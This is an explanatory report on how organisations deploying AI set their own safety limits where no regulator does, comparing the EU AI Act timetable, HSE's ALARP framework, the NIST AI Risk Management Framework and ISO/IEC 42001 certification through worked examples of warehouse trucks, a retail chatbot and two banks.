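# How organisations that deploy AI set safety limits when no regulator has done so

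## What a deployer has to decide when no rule sets the limit

A deployer is an organisation that puts an artificial intelligence (AI) system to use, whether it built the system or bought it. Examples include a hospital that uses a model to flag patients likely to deteriorate, an employer that ranks job applicants with software, and a company that runs driverless taxis. A developer builds an AI system or the model inside it. In some fields a regulator limits how much risk companies may impose on other people. For many uses of AI no regulator has set such a limit, so the deployer has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

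### What the decision consists of

Deploying an AI system usually involves five decisions. Suppose a warehouse firm is thinking of buying self-driving pallet trucks to work among its 200 staff. The first decision is whether to use them at all, which means comparing them with an alternative, such as the firm's current forklift drivers. The second is what to use them for, since a truck that performs well in a marked aisle may perform badly in a loading bay full of visiting lorry drivers. The third is what the trucks may do without human approval, such as how fast they may go or whether they may restart themselves after an emergency stop. For a software agent, these permissions would include which files it may open and how much money it may spend. The fourth is how to monitor the trucks, which means deciding what they record, who reads the records and how soon. Finally, the firm has to decide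 in advance what would make it stop using the trucks and who has the authority to give the order.

These answers depend on one another. Slow trucks in fenced aisles need less watching than fast ones in the open. A good answer can also become wrong when the vendor updates the software or the firm adds a night shift. Local evaluation is therefore important. It means testing a system on the deployer's own data and users, before or after launch, whereas the vendor's test results come from other sites.

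Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to reach its aims. "We accept only a very low risk of serious injury" expresses a tolerance, but nobody could show that the firm had broken it. A safety threshold is a stated, checkable limit at which the deployer holds a system back, restricts it or switches it off. An example is "If any truck passes within half a metre of a person at more than walking pace, the whole fleet stops until an engineer has found the cause." Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. An organisation that sets a threshold is in effect betting that it can defend the residual risk below it.

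### Where a limit could come from

A limit can come from a binding rule, which carries a legal penalty; from soft law, meaning published norms such as voluntary frameworks, codes and pledges that carry no legal penalty of their own; or from internal policy, which the organisation writes and can rewrite. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) counts company principles, such as Microsoft's, as soft law alongside the US government's NIST AI Risk Management Framework. The two are worth separating because a company cannot edit NIST's framework. But the framework leaves the level of risk tolerance to its users, so a deployer that adopts it still has to set the limit.

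The European Union came closest to setting binding rules across many fields, but then postponed most of them. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on developers (which it calls providers) and deployers of "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for systems built into products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

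The legislators changed the timetable, according to the preamble, because the technical standards and the national arrangements for supervising and assessing systems were late. The law firm Cooley (2026) points out that under the old timetable, companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. According to another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system that reaches the market before December 2027 falls under the duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. An employer that buys a hiring tool in mid-2027 and leaves its design unchanged may therefore work to its own limit for years. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

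Some European duties already apply. Deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI (the earlier wording required them to ensure it). Duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes have applied to new systems since August 2026, and since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned using AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. None of these rules limits how many good candidates an employer's software may wrongly reject.

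In the United States, Colorado has repealed the AI act it passed in 2024. At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites companies to submit their most capable models for government assessment up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists describes the order as entirely voluntary and says it rules out mandatory licensing. The Federation accepts soft law as a fast first step, but warns that leaving it in place indefinitely would produce a decade of commitments that nobody can enforce.

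### No standard seldom means no liability

A deployer with no specific rule to follow is still subject to general law. In a negligence claim, the court decides whether the organisation met the standard of care, which is the caution expected of a reasonable organisation in the same position. Where no statute sets that standard, lawyers argue over it using industry custom, published guidance and what the defendant knew. Discrimination law covers hiring and lending decisions whether a manager or a program makes them. Consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so a company that advertises a safety limit and ignores it may be in a worse legal position than one that advertised nothing.

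In workplace safety, a regulator has spelled out the deployer's duty. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 in Great Britain. The act sets goals without prescribing how to reach them, so HSE holds that it applies whatever the technology. An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety at work must assess the risk and reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE plans new guidance in 2026/27 on how this works for AI, but the duty already applies.

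General law can only partly replace a specific standard. It mostly takes effect after someone has been harmed, and that person has to notice the harm and be able to prove its cause. A rejected applicant, for example, may never learn that software made the decision. A court ruling on a past accident also gives a deployer only a rough idea of what number to set as a limit.

### Four ways to state a limit

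The simplest limit is an absolute ceiling, a level of risk that nobody may exceed whatever the benefit. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the regulator's 2001 account of how it makes decisions, bases this on equity, the idea that every person has a right to a certain level of protection. HSE says a ceiling can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases, and so to costs out of proportion to the benefit.

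A deployer can require the system to do at least as well as the people or older equipment it replaces. This rule is intuitive, and the deployer does not have to name an acceptable number of injuries. But the deployer does have to measure how safe present practice is, which many organisations have never done. If present practice is poor, the comparison also makes a poor standard look acceptable. And accidents can fall overall while rising for one group, which an average can hide.

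The third way is to weigh costs against benefits and adopt a safeguard if the harm it prevents is worth more than the safeguard costs. HSE objects that this puts no upper bound on risk, so a profitable enough activity could justify almost any danger to the people near it.

The fourth way is to weigh a risk against the burden of reducing it, with a presumption in favour of the safeguard. Under the principle known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", an organisation keeps reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test goes back to a 1949 English Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Under it, a mine owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may decline a safety measure only by showing gross disproportion between them. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for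 its own staff, gives two extremes. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly isn't.

HSE combines these ideas in what it calls the tolerability of risk framework. A ceiling marks off the unacceptable region at the top. At the bottom is a broadly acceptable region, where HSE would not usually ask for more. Between them a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP. For risks of death HSE put figures on the boundaries:

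| Boundary | Yearly risk of death to one person |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable for workers | above 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable for members of the public on whom others impose the risk | above 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable, for both | below about 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE proposed a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 a year on the chance of a single accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site.

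HSE describes these numbers as guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the fatality rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000, roughly a twentieth of the upper limit for workers. If that limit had been the only requirement, the industry could have become about twenty times more dangerous without breaching it. Most of the reduction in risk comes from the obligation to keep lowering it below the limit.

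Action may be needed even when the average risk is low. In the late 1990s, the public's yearly risk of dying from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is inside the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and leaving their tenants to bear the danger.

The framework is a tool for regulators. HSE says it still relies on the framework but that the framework is not guidance for the organisations HSE regulates, although some industry bodies use it. The detailed ALARP guidelines for inspectors have been under review since at least June 2025, when HSE (2025) said it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

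### A worked example

Return to the warehouse, with invented numbers. The firm estimates that each of its 200 workers runs a 1 in 50,000 risk per year of being killed by a truck. That lies in the middle region, so the firm must ask what more it could do. A second set of sensors with its own emergency stop would cut the risk to 1 in 200,000 and would last ten years. The expected number of deaths avoided is

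200 × (1/50,000 − 1/200,000) × 10 = 0.03.

In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million for such calculations, so the benefit is £30,000, ignoring injuries and without discounting later years. If the sensors cost £60,000, the firm would reject them on an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Under ALARP, it can reject them only if a cost of twice the benefit is grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula for deciding this, but it records a rule of thumb from its nuclear inspectors that firms should accept costs of up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, twice the benefit for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. On that rule the firm should buy the sensors.

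If they cost £140,000, the ratio is about 4.7 and the firm has a case for refusing, but that case depends on a price from 2001. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now withdrawn document on major chemical hazards, used £1.65 million for 2008. That raises the benefit to £49,500 and lowers the ratio to 2.8, under the line again. A firm that never updates the figure can justify refusing a safeguard without changing its written policy. For this sort of reason, HSE asks firms to vary their assumptions to see whether the answer changes, and does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument.

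The first number is the least reliable. At an annual risk of death of 1 in 50,000 per worker, a site with 200 workers would expect one death in 250 years, so the firm cannot learn the risk from its own accident record. It has to estimate the risk from near misses, tests and other people's sites. HSE's published boundaries also cover only death, while a hiring tool or a customer-service agent does other kinds of harm. For toxic substances, HSE often could not calculate the probability of illness, so it limited their concentration in the air instead. Most AI thresholds will likewise have to limit something measurable that stands in for the harm, such as an error rate or a count of near misses.

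### How to recognise drift

A deployer drifts toward minimal compliance when, over time, it loosens its own standard or comes to do only the least that still counts as meeting it. One reason to expect this is that a limit costs the deployer money when it stops a system, while the benefit goes largely to people outside the firm who will never know they were spared. Another is that the deployer can relax a limit without penalty if nobody outside the firm can see it.

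An outsider can look for four signs that a deployer is weakening its safety limits. The most direct is a looser limit, such as a minimum distance cut from half a metre to thirty centimetres in the next version of the policy. The second is practice that falls short of an unchanged policy, as when an engineer is supposed to review every stop but supervisors are logged restarting trucks within a minute. Organisational researchers call this gap between written policy and what staff do decoupling. The third is a narrower scope, as when a rule for "all vehicles" comes to exclude trucks on trial, and most trucks are on trial. The fourth is weaker checking, which catches fewer breaches even though the written limit is just as strict. For example, the deployer may replace an outside inspector with a self-assessment form, or a test on the warehouse floor with the vendor's certificate.

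None of these is proof by itself. HSE tells its inspectors that an organisation may relax a standard it set higher than the law required, provided the risk is still as low as reasonably practicable, and that it may loosen controls when sound evidence shows a hazard is smaller than people had thought. But British employers can relax a standard only so far, because HSE expects "relevant good practice as a minimum", according to its *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases*. A new use of AI may have no recognised good practice yet, in which case a deployer that relaxes its standard has no definite minimum to keep to.

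The rival expectation is that organisations learn. They start with a guess based on little data, run the system, see what goes wrong, and raise the standard as they understand the risk better and safeguards get cheaper. If so, changes to a limit should follow incidents and test results, and a fair share of them should make it stricter. If limits drift instead, changes should follow deadlines and costs, and mostly loosen the limit. Telling the two apart requires dated versions of the policy and a record of what happened between them, which many deployers do not publish.

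Older industries do learn this way. After several fatal accidents with tower cranes, HSE investigated, ran experiments on the mechanical failures and worked with the industry to agree on better practice. The British code for using tower cranes changed as a result. But the industry was working with a regulator that could investigate every death and prosecute.

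## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: a procedure that leaves the limit to the user

A deployer that has to set its own limit can get free help from the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published on 26 January 2023. NIST is the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and it does not regulate how companies use AI. Congress told NIST to develop the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the agency gathered views through a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The framework is voluntary and meant for organisations of every size and sector. NIST does not certify users or check on companies that say they follow it, though a state law can make following it count towards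 a legal defence.

The first part of the framework explains how to think about AI risk and lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, such as reliability, safety, privacy and fairness. The second part, called the Core, sorts the work of managing risk into four functions:

- Govern covers the organisation as a whole: its policies, who answers for what, and how senior managers take responsibility for decisions about AI.
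- Map means describing a particular system, what it is for, where it will run and whom it could harm.
- Measure means testing the system for the risks found in mapping, and continuing to test it in use.
- Manage means deciding whether to go ahead, dealing with the most serious risks first, and being able to switch the system off.

NIST also publishes profiles, which apply the framework to one technology or sector. The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 deals with systems that produce text, images and other content. It names twelve risks that such systems create or make worse, including "confabulation", where a system confidently states something false, and people trusting the system too much. The profile suggests about 200 actions, grouped under the framework's four functions. One is to set minimum thresholds for performance and use them when deciding whether to approve a launch, but the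 profile gives no values for them. NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes the profile as a way for organisations to choose actions that suit their own goals and priorities.

### What NIST says about risk tolerance

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because the acceptable level of risk is "highly contextual" and depends on the use. Organisations should follow any existing rules or guidelines from their sector, profession or regulator. Where none exist, they should "define reasonable risk tolerance", after which they can use the framework to manage the risks and document how they did it.

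The organisation therefore has to set the limit itself. By carrying out the four functions, it will learn how often a system fails and whom the failures hurt, but not how many failures are too many. The only constraint is the word "reasonable", which NIST does not define. NIST also offers no equivalent of the ALARP test of gross disproportion, which British employers can apply. It notes that tolerances may differ between organisations because of their "organizational priorities and resource considerations". That is surely an accurate description, but a company's small budget does not reduce the risk to its customers.

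Some deployers have sector guidance to follow. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gives its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, including in customer service (OCC, 2026). It covers permitted uses, human control, testing and independent challenge, and suggests a way to sort systems into risk tiers. A bank that puts a chatbot online would have to start with this framework, but a furniture shop has no comparable guidance.

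A few paragraphs later, NIST comes closer to setting a limit. It says that if a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. This is largely circular, because the organisation decides what is unacceptable when it sets its risk tolerance. But NIST gives three examples of unacceptable risk that do not depend on that tolerance: the system is already doing severe harm, is about to do significant damage, or could cause a catastrophe. A company whose product is seriously injuring people therefore cannot claim to follow the framework just because its policy sets a high tolerance.

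This sets a minimum, though a low one. Two of the three examples apply only when harm has begun or is about to, and they would not obviously cover a system that costs thousands of people a little money each. NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" to uses for which nobody has worked out how to specify a risk tolerance. A cautious deployer could take that as a reason to wait, but NIST does not say that deployers should.

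### Working through a customer-service chatbot

Suppose a household appliance retailer wants to put a chatbot online using a model bought from a developer. The retailer expects 40,000 conversations a month about refunds and warranties, and 200 about possible hazards, such as a tumble dryer that smells of burning. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Under Govern, the company decides who will be responsible for the chatbot. NIST wants organisations to document roles clearly and senior leaders to take responsibility for decisions about risk, but it does not tell them whom to choose. The company chooses its head of complaints over the more obvious candidate, the product manager, whose bonus depends on how many phone calls the chatbot saves.

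Under Map, the company writes down what could go wrong. A wrong answer about a refund costs a customer £30 on average and will happen fairly often. Dangerous advice, such as telling someone to run the dryer again and see, will be rare but could kill. The Core also includes determining and documenting risk tolerance at this stage. NIST points out that a system meant to replace human work needs some human baseline for comparison, and that baselines are hard to draw up because AI systems do tasks differently from people. The company checks 500 old chats handled by its staff, finds 10 materially wrong answers (2%), and sets that rate as the chatbot's limit.

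Using the framework, the company compared the chatbot with its staff, but it chose the 2% limit itself. It could have demanded half the human error rate, arguing that software should improve on present practice, or accepted 5% because the chatbot is available overnight. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 500 chats. The true human error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%.

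Under Measure, the company asks the chatbot 1,000 real questions from past customers and finds 12 materially wrong answers, or 1.2%. It can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.9%, which is just inside the limit. It also runs 300 test conversations about hazards and finds no dangerous advice. But when a test of *n* trials produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the same level of confidence. Here that is 3/300, or 1%, and 1% of 200 conversations is two customers a month. Showing that the rate is much lower would take thousands more tests, so the company redesigns the chatbot to pass questions about hazards to a person instead of answering them.

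At this step, NIST warns that laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use, that people can game or oversimplify a metric, and that the developer may measure risk differently from the deployer. The company therefore has good reason to run its own tests and to keep checking live conversations after launch.

Under the Manage function, the company decides to launch the chatbot and writes down when it will stop. Each week, staff from outside the chatbot team will read 400 randomly chosen conversations about refunds and warranties.

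| | Refunds and warranties | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | No more than 8 materially wrong answers in the weekly sample of 400 | No confirmed case of dangerous advice |
| Owner | Head of complaints | Head of complaints, or the duty manager at nights and weekends |
| Stopping rule | The chatbot stops answering on these subjects by the next working day, until it passes the 1,000-question test again | The whole chatbot goes offline within 15 minutes, until the head of complaints has approved a fix |

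The Core supports most of the table's structure. It calls for monitoring after launch and for assigning responsibility for disengaging or deactivating a system that performs badly. It does not help the company choose the numbers, which involve a trade-off. If the chatbot's true error rate stays at 1.2%, the sample will exceed the limit by chance about one week in 18, and the company will switch off a system that has not got worse. If the true rate doubles to 2.4%, the sample will exceed the limit in only about six weeks out of ten. A larger sample would reduce both kinds of mistake, but reading 400 conversations at five minutes each already takes 33 hours a week.

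Even when everything works, the chatbot's 1.2% error rate means that it misleads 480 customers a month, who lose about £14,400 in total. NIST asks organisations to document this residual risk, partly so that users know how the system could harm them. The company could do this with a notice advising customers to check refund terms before acting on an answer.

### Can a company follow the framework with any tolerance it likes?

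Suppose two competitors buy the same chatbot and measure the same error rate of 1.2% in testing. One has set its limit at 1% and holds the chatbot back. The other, with a limit of 5%, launches it and would keep using it even if it misled 2,000 customers a month. Both have named an owner, mapped the harms, run the tests and documented everything, so both can truthfully say they follow the NIST framework. A customer therefore learns very little from that claim.

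The same gap allows a company to loosen its limit after exceeding it. If the weekly sample turns up nine wrong answers, the retailer can respond by raising its limit to twelve, and nothing in the framework forbids this. NIST expects tolerances to change as systems, policies and norms evolve, and does not distinguish between tightening a limit and loosening one. The framework does make the change easier to detect, because a company that has documented its tolerance has a record of the earlier limit, provided it keeps the old version and lets somebody see it.

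NIST argues that limits depend on context. An error rate of 2% may be fine for refund questions but would be reckless for drug doses, so a single number for all sectors would be far too strict for some users and far too lax for others. This is a good argument against a universal number, but a weaker one against saying what makes a tolerance reasonable, which HSE did for everything from building sites to chemical plants. The argument also doesn't rule out numbers in a profile for a narrow field, where the context is known.

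In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out NIST's plan for its next profile, which will cover critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. They promise practical and measurable steps, and their examples include robots with fail-safe controllers and prediction systems with verifiable performance guarantees. They also want the profile to help operators tell suppliers what they require. But they do not propose limits, and operators would apparently still have to set their own.

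NIST writes that organisations need accountability, a suitable culture and the right incentives, and that using the framework alone will not provide them.

### How many organisations use it

Surveys are better at showing how many organisations claim to follow a framework than what those organisations do. The best early attempt to separate the two was *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024), though it did not ask about NIST in particular. It surveyed senior executives at 1,000 large companies around the world in February and March 2024. The researchers, from Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, gave each company two scores out of 100. The first was for organisational measures, such as policies, risk assessment and training. The second was for specific safeguards that the company had put fully into operation, such as testing for bias or defending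 against attacks.

While 9% of companies reached the top level on organisational measures, 0.8% reached it on safeguards in operation, and none reached it on both. The average company had fully implemented only about 35% of the safeguards relevant to the risks it had named, and 7% of companies had fully implemented none. This looks like decoupling, the gap between policy and practice.

The gap between 9% and 0.8% exaggerates how far practice lags behind policy, however, because a company could earn partial credit for a half-built policy but none for a half-built safeguard. The average of 35% is more informative, but it may well be too high. Executives were describing their own companies, and Reuel and colleagues warn that such answers tend to be flattering. Their sample also left out companies with revenue below about $500 million. Most companies (88%) thought that the developers of generative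 AI models, not the organisations using them, were responsible for reducing the risks.

Stanford HAI's more recent *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports that 33% of respondents named the NIST framework as an influence on their responsible AI practices in 2025. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, came first with 60%, and 36% named ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year.

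The 33% measures the framework's influence, which is broader than its use. A manager could honestly name the framework after borrowing one list of risks from it or after working through all four functions. The share among all deployers is also probably lower, because an organisation where nobody works on AI governance, risk or investment could hardly have taken part in the survey. MUFG's *AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, traces company data in the AI Index to a survey of nearly 500 respondents by Stanford and the consultancy McKinsey. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) explains that respondents to that survey had direct responsibility for, or expertise in, those areas.

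McKinsey also scored how developed these organisations' practices were. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year, on a scale that McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes as running from 0 to 4. Part of the rise may come from a change in the scoring, because McKinsey added a category for AI agents between the two surveys. For almost every type of risk, more respondents considered it relevant than were doing anything about it. Organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI averaged 2.6, against 1.8 for those without. That fits the advice to name an owner, but McKinsey counts governance in the score, so some of the difference comes from how the score is calculated.

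The most useful evidence on the stopping rule comes from a poll of more than 3,400 people by ISACA, a professional association for those who audit and secure computer systems. ISACA (2026) found that 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% thought it could do so within an hour. When asked who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm, 20% did not know. The poll counts individuals, not organisations, and some of them may not be involved in shutting systems down. Still, they work in audit, security and governance, and a stopping rule that such staff have not heard of may not work when it is needed.

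According to ISACA (2026), the share of organisations that train all their employees on AI rose from 22% in 2025 to 33%. Compliance Week and the software vendor konaAI surveyed a smaller group, 193 leaders in compliance, risk and audit, for the *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* (2026). More than 83% reported using AI tools, but only about 25% had a strong governance framework. Together, the surveys suggest that written policies are spreading quickly and working safeguards more slowly. They don't show whether any organisation's limits have loosened, because none of the results include what the limits were.

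### The revision ordered in 2025

NIST is now rewriting the framework for reasons that have little to do with risk tolerance. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This would shorten the framework's list of harms, but deployers would still set the limit themselves.

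More than a year later, the 2023 version is still current. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March 2026, lists the revised framework under the heading "Looking Ahead". The agency's website still describes the revision as in progress, and no public draft seems to have appeared by the end of November 2026. The vocabulary may also change. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence*, the new version of its AI page, already uses the term but still describes the agency's guidelines as voluntary.

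In the meantime, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance, open for comment until 7 December, on managing technology risks, including those of AI, alongside an organisation's other risks. The guidance encourages organisations to express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them. That should help the retailer's head of complaints get the board's attention. But customers, not the retailer, lose the £14,400 a month, so it would appear in the retailer's account of its risks only if enough of them complained about the chatbot, claimed the money back or shopped elsewhere.

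## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how an organisation manages AI

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an outside auditor examines how a company manages AI and, if it passes, the company gets a certificate it can show customers. This is stronger evidence than a company's own statement that it follows the NIST framework, which NIST does not check. Two non-governmental bodies in Geneva published the standard in December 2023: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). CEPA, a think tank, lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certificate holders.

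ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs a process, not how well its product performs. It has the same structure as ISO 9001, the standard for managing quality. A bakery with an ISO 9001 certificate has shown an auditor that it has a method for finding and correcting faults in its bread, but the auditor need not have tested the bread itself.

### What the standard requires

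The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces the full text of the international standard. A company first decides which parts of its business the management system will cover. Its top managers then issue an AI policy and assign responsibilities.

Next, the company must set criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks". In effect, it sets its own risk tolerance, and the standard contains no suggested values for it. The company assesses its AI systems against these criteria, considering the possible consequences for itself, for individuals and for society. It must also carry out an impact assessment of how a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people. It must take the results into account, but it decides whether anyone outside the company may see them.

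To reduce the risks, the company chooses safeguards, which the standard calls controls. Annex A lists 38 of them in nine groups. They include monitoring a system in operation, keeping logs while it is in use, and giving staff a way to raise concerns and outsiders a way to report harm. A company can leave out controls it considers unnecessary, but it must list its choices in a statement of applicability and justify each omission. Managers the company designates then approve the plan and accept the risk that remains. Of the 38 controls, 25 require the company to document something, and none sets a level of performance.

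The company must also conduct internal audits at planned intervals, using auditors who can be impartial, and top management must review the results. If the company finds it has broken a requirement, it must correct the problem, consider whether the cause needs removing and check that the remedy worked.

This is stricter than the NIST framework in two ways. A company that never set any risk criteria would fail the audit, and companies must control changes to their documents, for example by keeping track of versions. If a company loosens a limit, its auditor should therefore be able to find the old one. But the standard does not require the new limit to be as strict. It requires companies to keep improving the "suitability, adequacy and effectiveness" of the management system, and it defines effectiveness by whether the organisation achieves the results it planned, so a company that plans for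 worse results can still count as just as effective.

### From application to certificate

NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, sells certification and describes the steps. It first asks about the company's AI systems and how many employees work on them. It uses the number of employees to set a basic audit length, then adjusts that for factors such as complex systems, sensitive uses and reliance on outside suppliers.

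In Stage 1, the auditors mainly review documents. They check that the company has defined its scope, designed its controls and secured its managers' commitment, and they point out any gaps. In Stage 2, they examine whether the company has put the system into effect and whether it works. If NSAI grants a certificate, auditors usually return every year for a surveillance audit, and the company must recertify every three years.

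AWS obtained its certificate in November 2024. It covered only Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe, so it gave customers no evidence about how Amazon managed its other AI services. A year later, AWS announced that it had passed its first surveillance audit with no findings.

A certificate gives little detail about what the auditors accepted. Auditdata (2026), a company in Copenhagen, has published one that covers the use of AI in software development, consulting and internal processes. It refers to version 02 of the company's statement of applicability, sets a date for the next audit and includes a warning that it does not authorise the labelling of products. A customer would have to ask for the statement itself to find out which controls the company left out.

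Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) says buyers should ask for that as well as the certificate number and the date the certifier gained accreditation for this standard. Tesseract Academy sells audits of such claims, so it stands to gain from buyers' doubts, but buyers can make these requests for free. A buyer who cares about safety should also ask for the risk criteria.

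A supplier may also replace the model inside a product several times between yearly audits. *適合性評価サブワーキンググループ（適合性評価 SWG） 2025 年度活動報告書* (2026), the annual report of a working group at Japan's AI Safety Institute, notes that one-off assessments work poorly for systems that keep changing. It concludes that certifying the management system is not enough to show that an organisation governs its AI adequately.

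### Who checks the certifier

ISO inspects nobody. Certification bodies, most of them private, audit companies, and an accreditation body in turn assesses whether a certification body is competent. ISMS-AC (2026), which accredits certifiers in Japan, sets out which standard applies at each level:

| Organisation | Who assesses it | Standard it must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Company that builds or uses AI | Certification body | ISO/IEC 42001 |
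| Certification body | Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 42006 |
| Accreditation body | Other accreditation bodies, under mutual-recognition agreements | ISO/IEC 17011 |

ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, about nineteen months after companies could first seek certification. Until then, accreditation bodies judged certifiers by more general rules. The American body ANAB accredited the audit firm Schellman under those rules in September 2024. According to Tesseract Academy, an early certificate still has some value, but the assurance behind it is different. ISMS-AC began taking applications under the new standard the day after it came out, and accredited its first two certifiers in January 2026.

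The new standard, ISO/IEC 42006, supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the general rules for certifying management systems. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), from India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces much of the wording of both. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every auditor to be able to apply knowledge of AI, though team members may divide knowledge of the client's particular technology among themselves. A team that finds signs of serious harm to people must be able to trace them to the part of the management system responsible. This is the closest the rules come to judging outcomes, but it helps only if someone has noticed and recorded the harm.

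ISO/IEC 42006 also restricts what certifiers may sell. The general rules already barred them from advising on management systems and from carrying out a client's internal audits. The new standard extends the ban to advice on information security, data protection and risk management, and does not let certifiers avoid it by calling an internal audit an "inspection". Certifiers also need insurance or an equivalent. ISO (2025) includes a binding annex on audit time, which should make it harder to win clients by offering a very short audit.

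### Two banks with the same certificate

Two hypothetical banks, Alder and Birch, each have 500,000 customers and use similar software to freeze accounts that look fraudulent. When the software is wrong, an honest customer may be unable to pay the rent. Alder's risk criteria allow up to 50 wrongly frozen accounts a month, while Birch's allow up to 1,000.

Both banks carry out an impact assessment and record that a freeze can leave a family without money for food. They log every freeze, monitor the error rate and give customers a number to call. Because they bought the software, they leave out some of the controls on developing AI and explain why. At each bank, the chief risk officer accepts the residual risk. Both sets of documents pass stage 1.

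At stage 2, Birch's records show about 700 wrongful freezes a month. The auditor has no objection, because that is within Birch's limit and managers have reviewed the figures every quarter as planned. Alder's records show 60 wrongful freezes in March and 64 in April. Both figures exceed Alder's limit, and nobody investigated. The auditor records a nonconformity, the standard's term for a failure to meet a requirement. Alder has to correct it, even though its customers are less than a tenth as likely as Birch's to lose access to their money.

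The auditor could still challenge Birch, because the standard requires a company to consider its impact assessment when it assesses risk. Birch would have to explain how it reconciles 1,000 frozen accounts with what it wrote about hungry families. It might answer that undetected fraud would cost its customers more. If the auditor found that unconvincing, they would still have no maximum to enforce, because the standard doesn't set one. A banking rule that limited wrongful freezes would change the result, because the standard requires a company to commit to meeting its legal obligations.

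Alder can correct its problem by improving the software or by raising its limit to 70. Raising the limit is cheaper, and Alder may well pass the next audit if it documents the change and its managers approve it. Certification therefore gives companies a reason to avoid strict limits, which are easier to break. The NIST framework is not audited, so companies have no audit to pass by loosening their limits.

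Customers would have to reward Alder for its stricter limit to offset this, but they cannot see that limit. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares the result to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims, so the better seller earns nothing extra. The paper proposes certifying what a system does to people in use. Its publisher, the Digital Trust Council, promotes certification of that kind. The proposal would need an agreed way to measure outcomes, which looks feasible for wrongly frozen accounts but would be much harder for, say, a chatbot's effects on its users' judgement.

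ISO/IEC 42001 deliberately leaves the limit open because it is meant for organisations of any size and in any sector. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) observes that the standard leaves unacceptable risk to be defined by context, contracts or the law. European law may not define it in much detail. The European standards bodies are writing separate standards for the AI Act, and their draft on risk management, as summarised in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Companies that follow the European standards will be legally presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act once the European Commission has formally recognised the standards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring that presumption, although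 much of the preparatory work is the same.

### How many certificates exist

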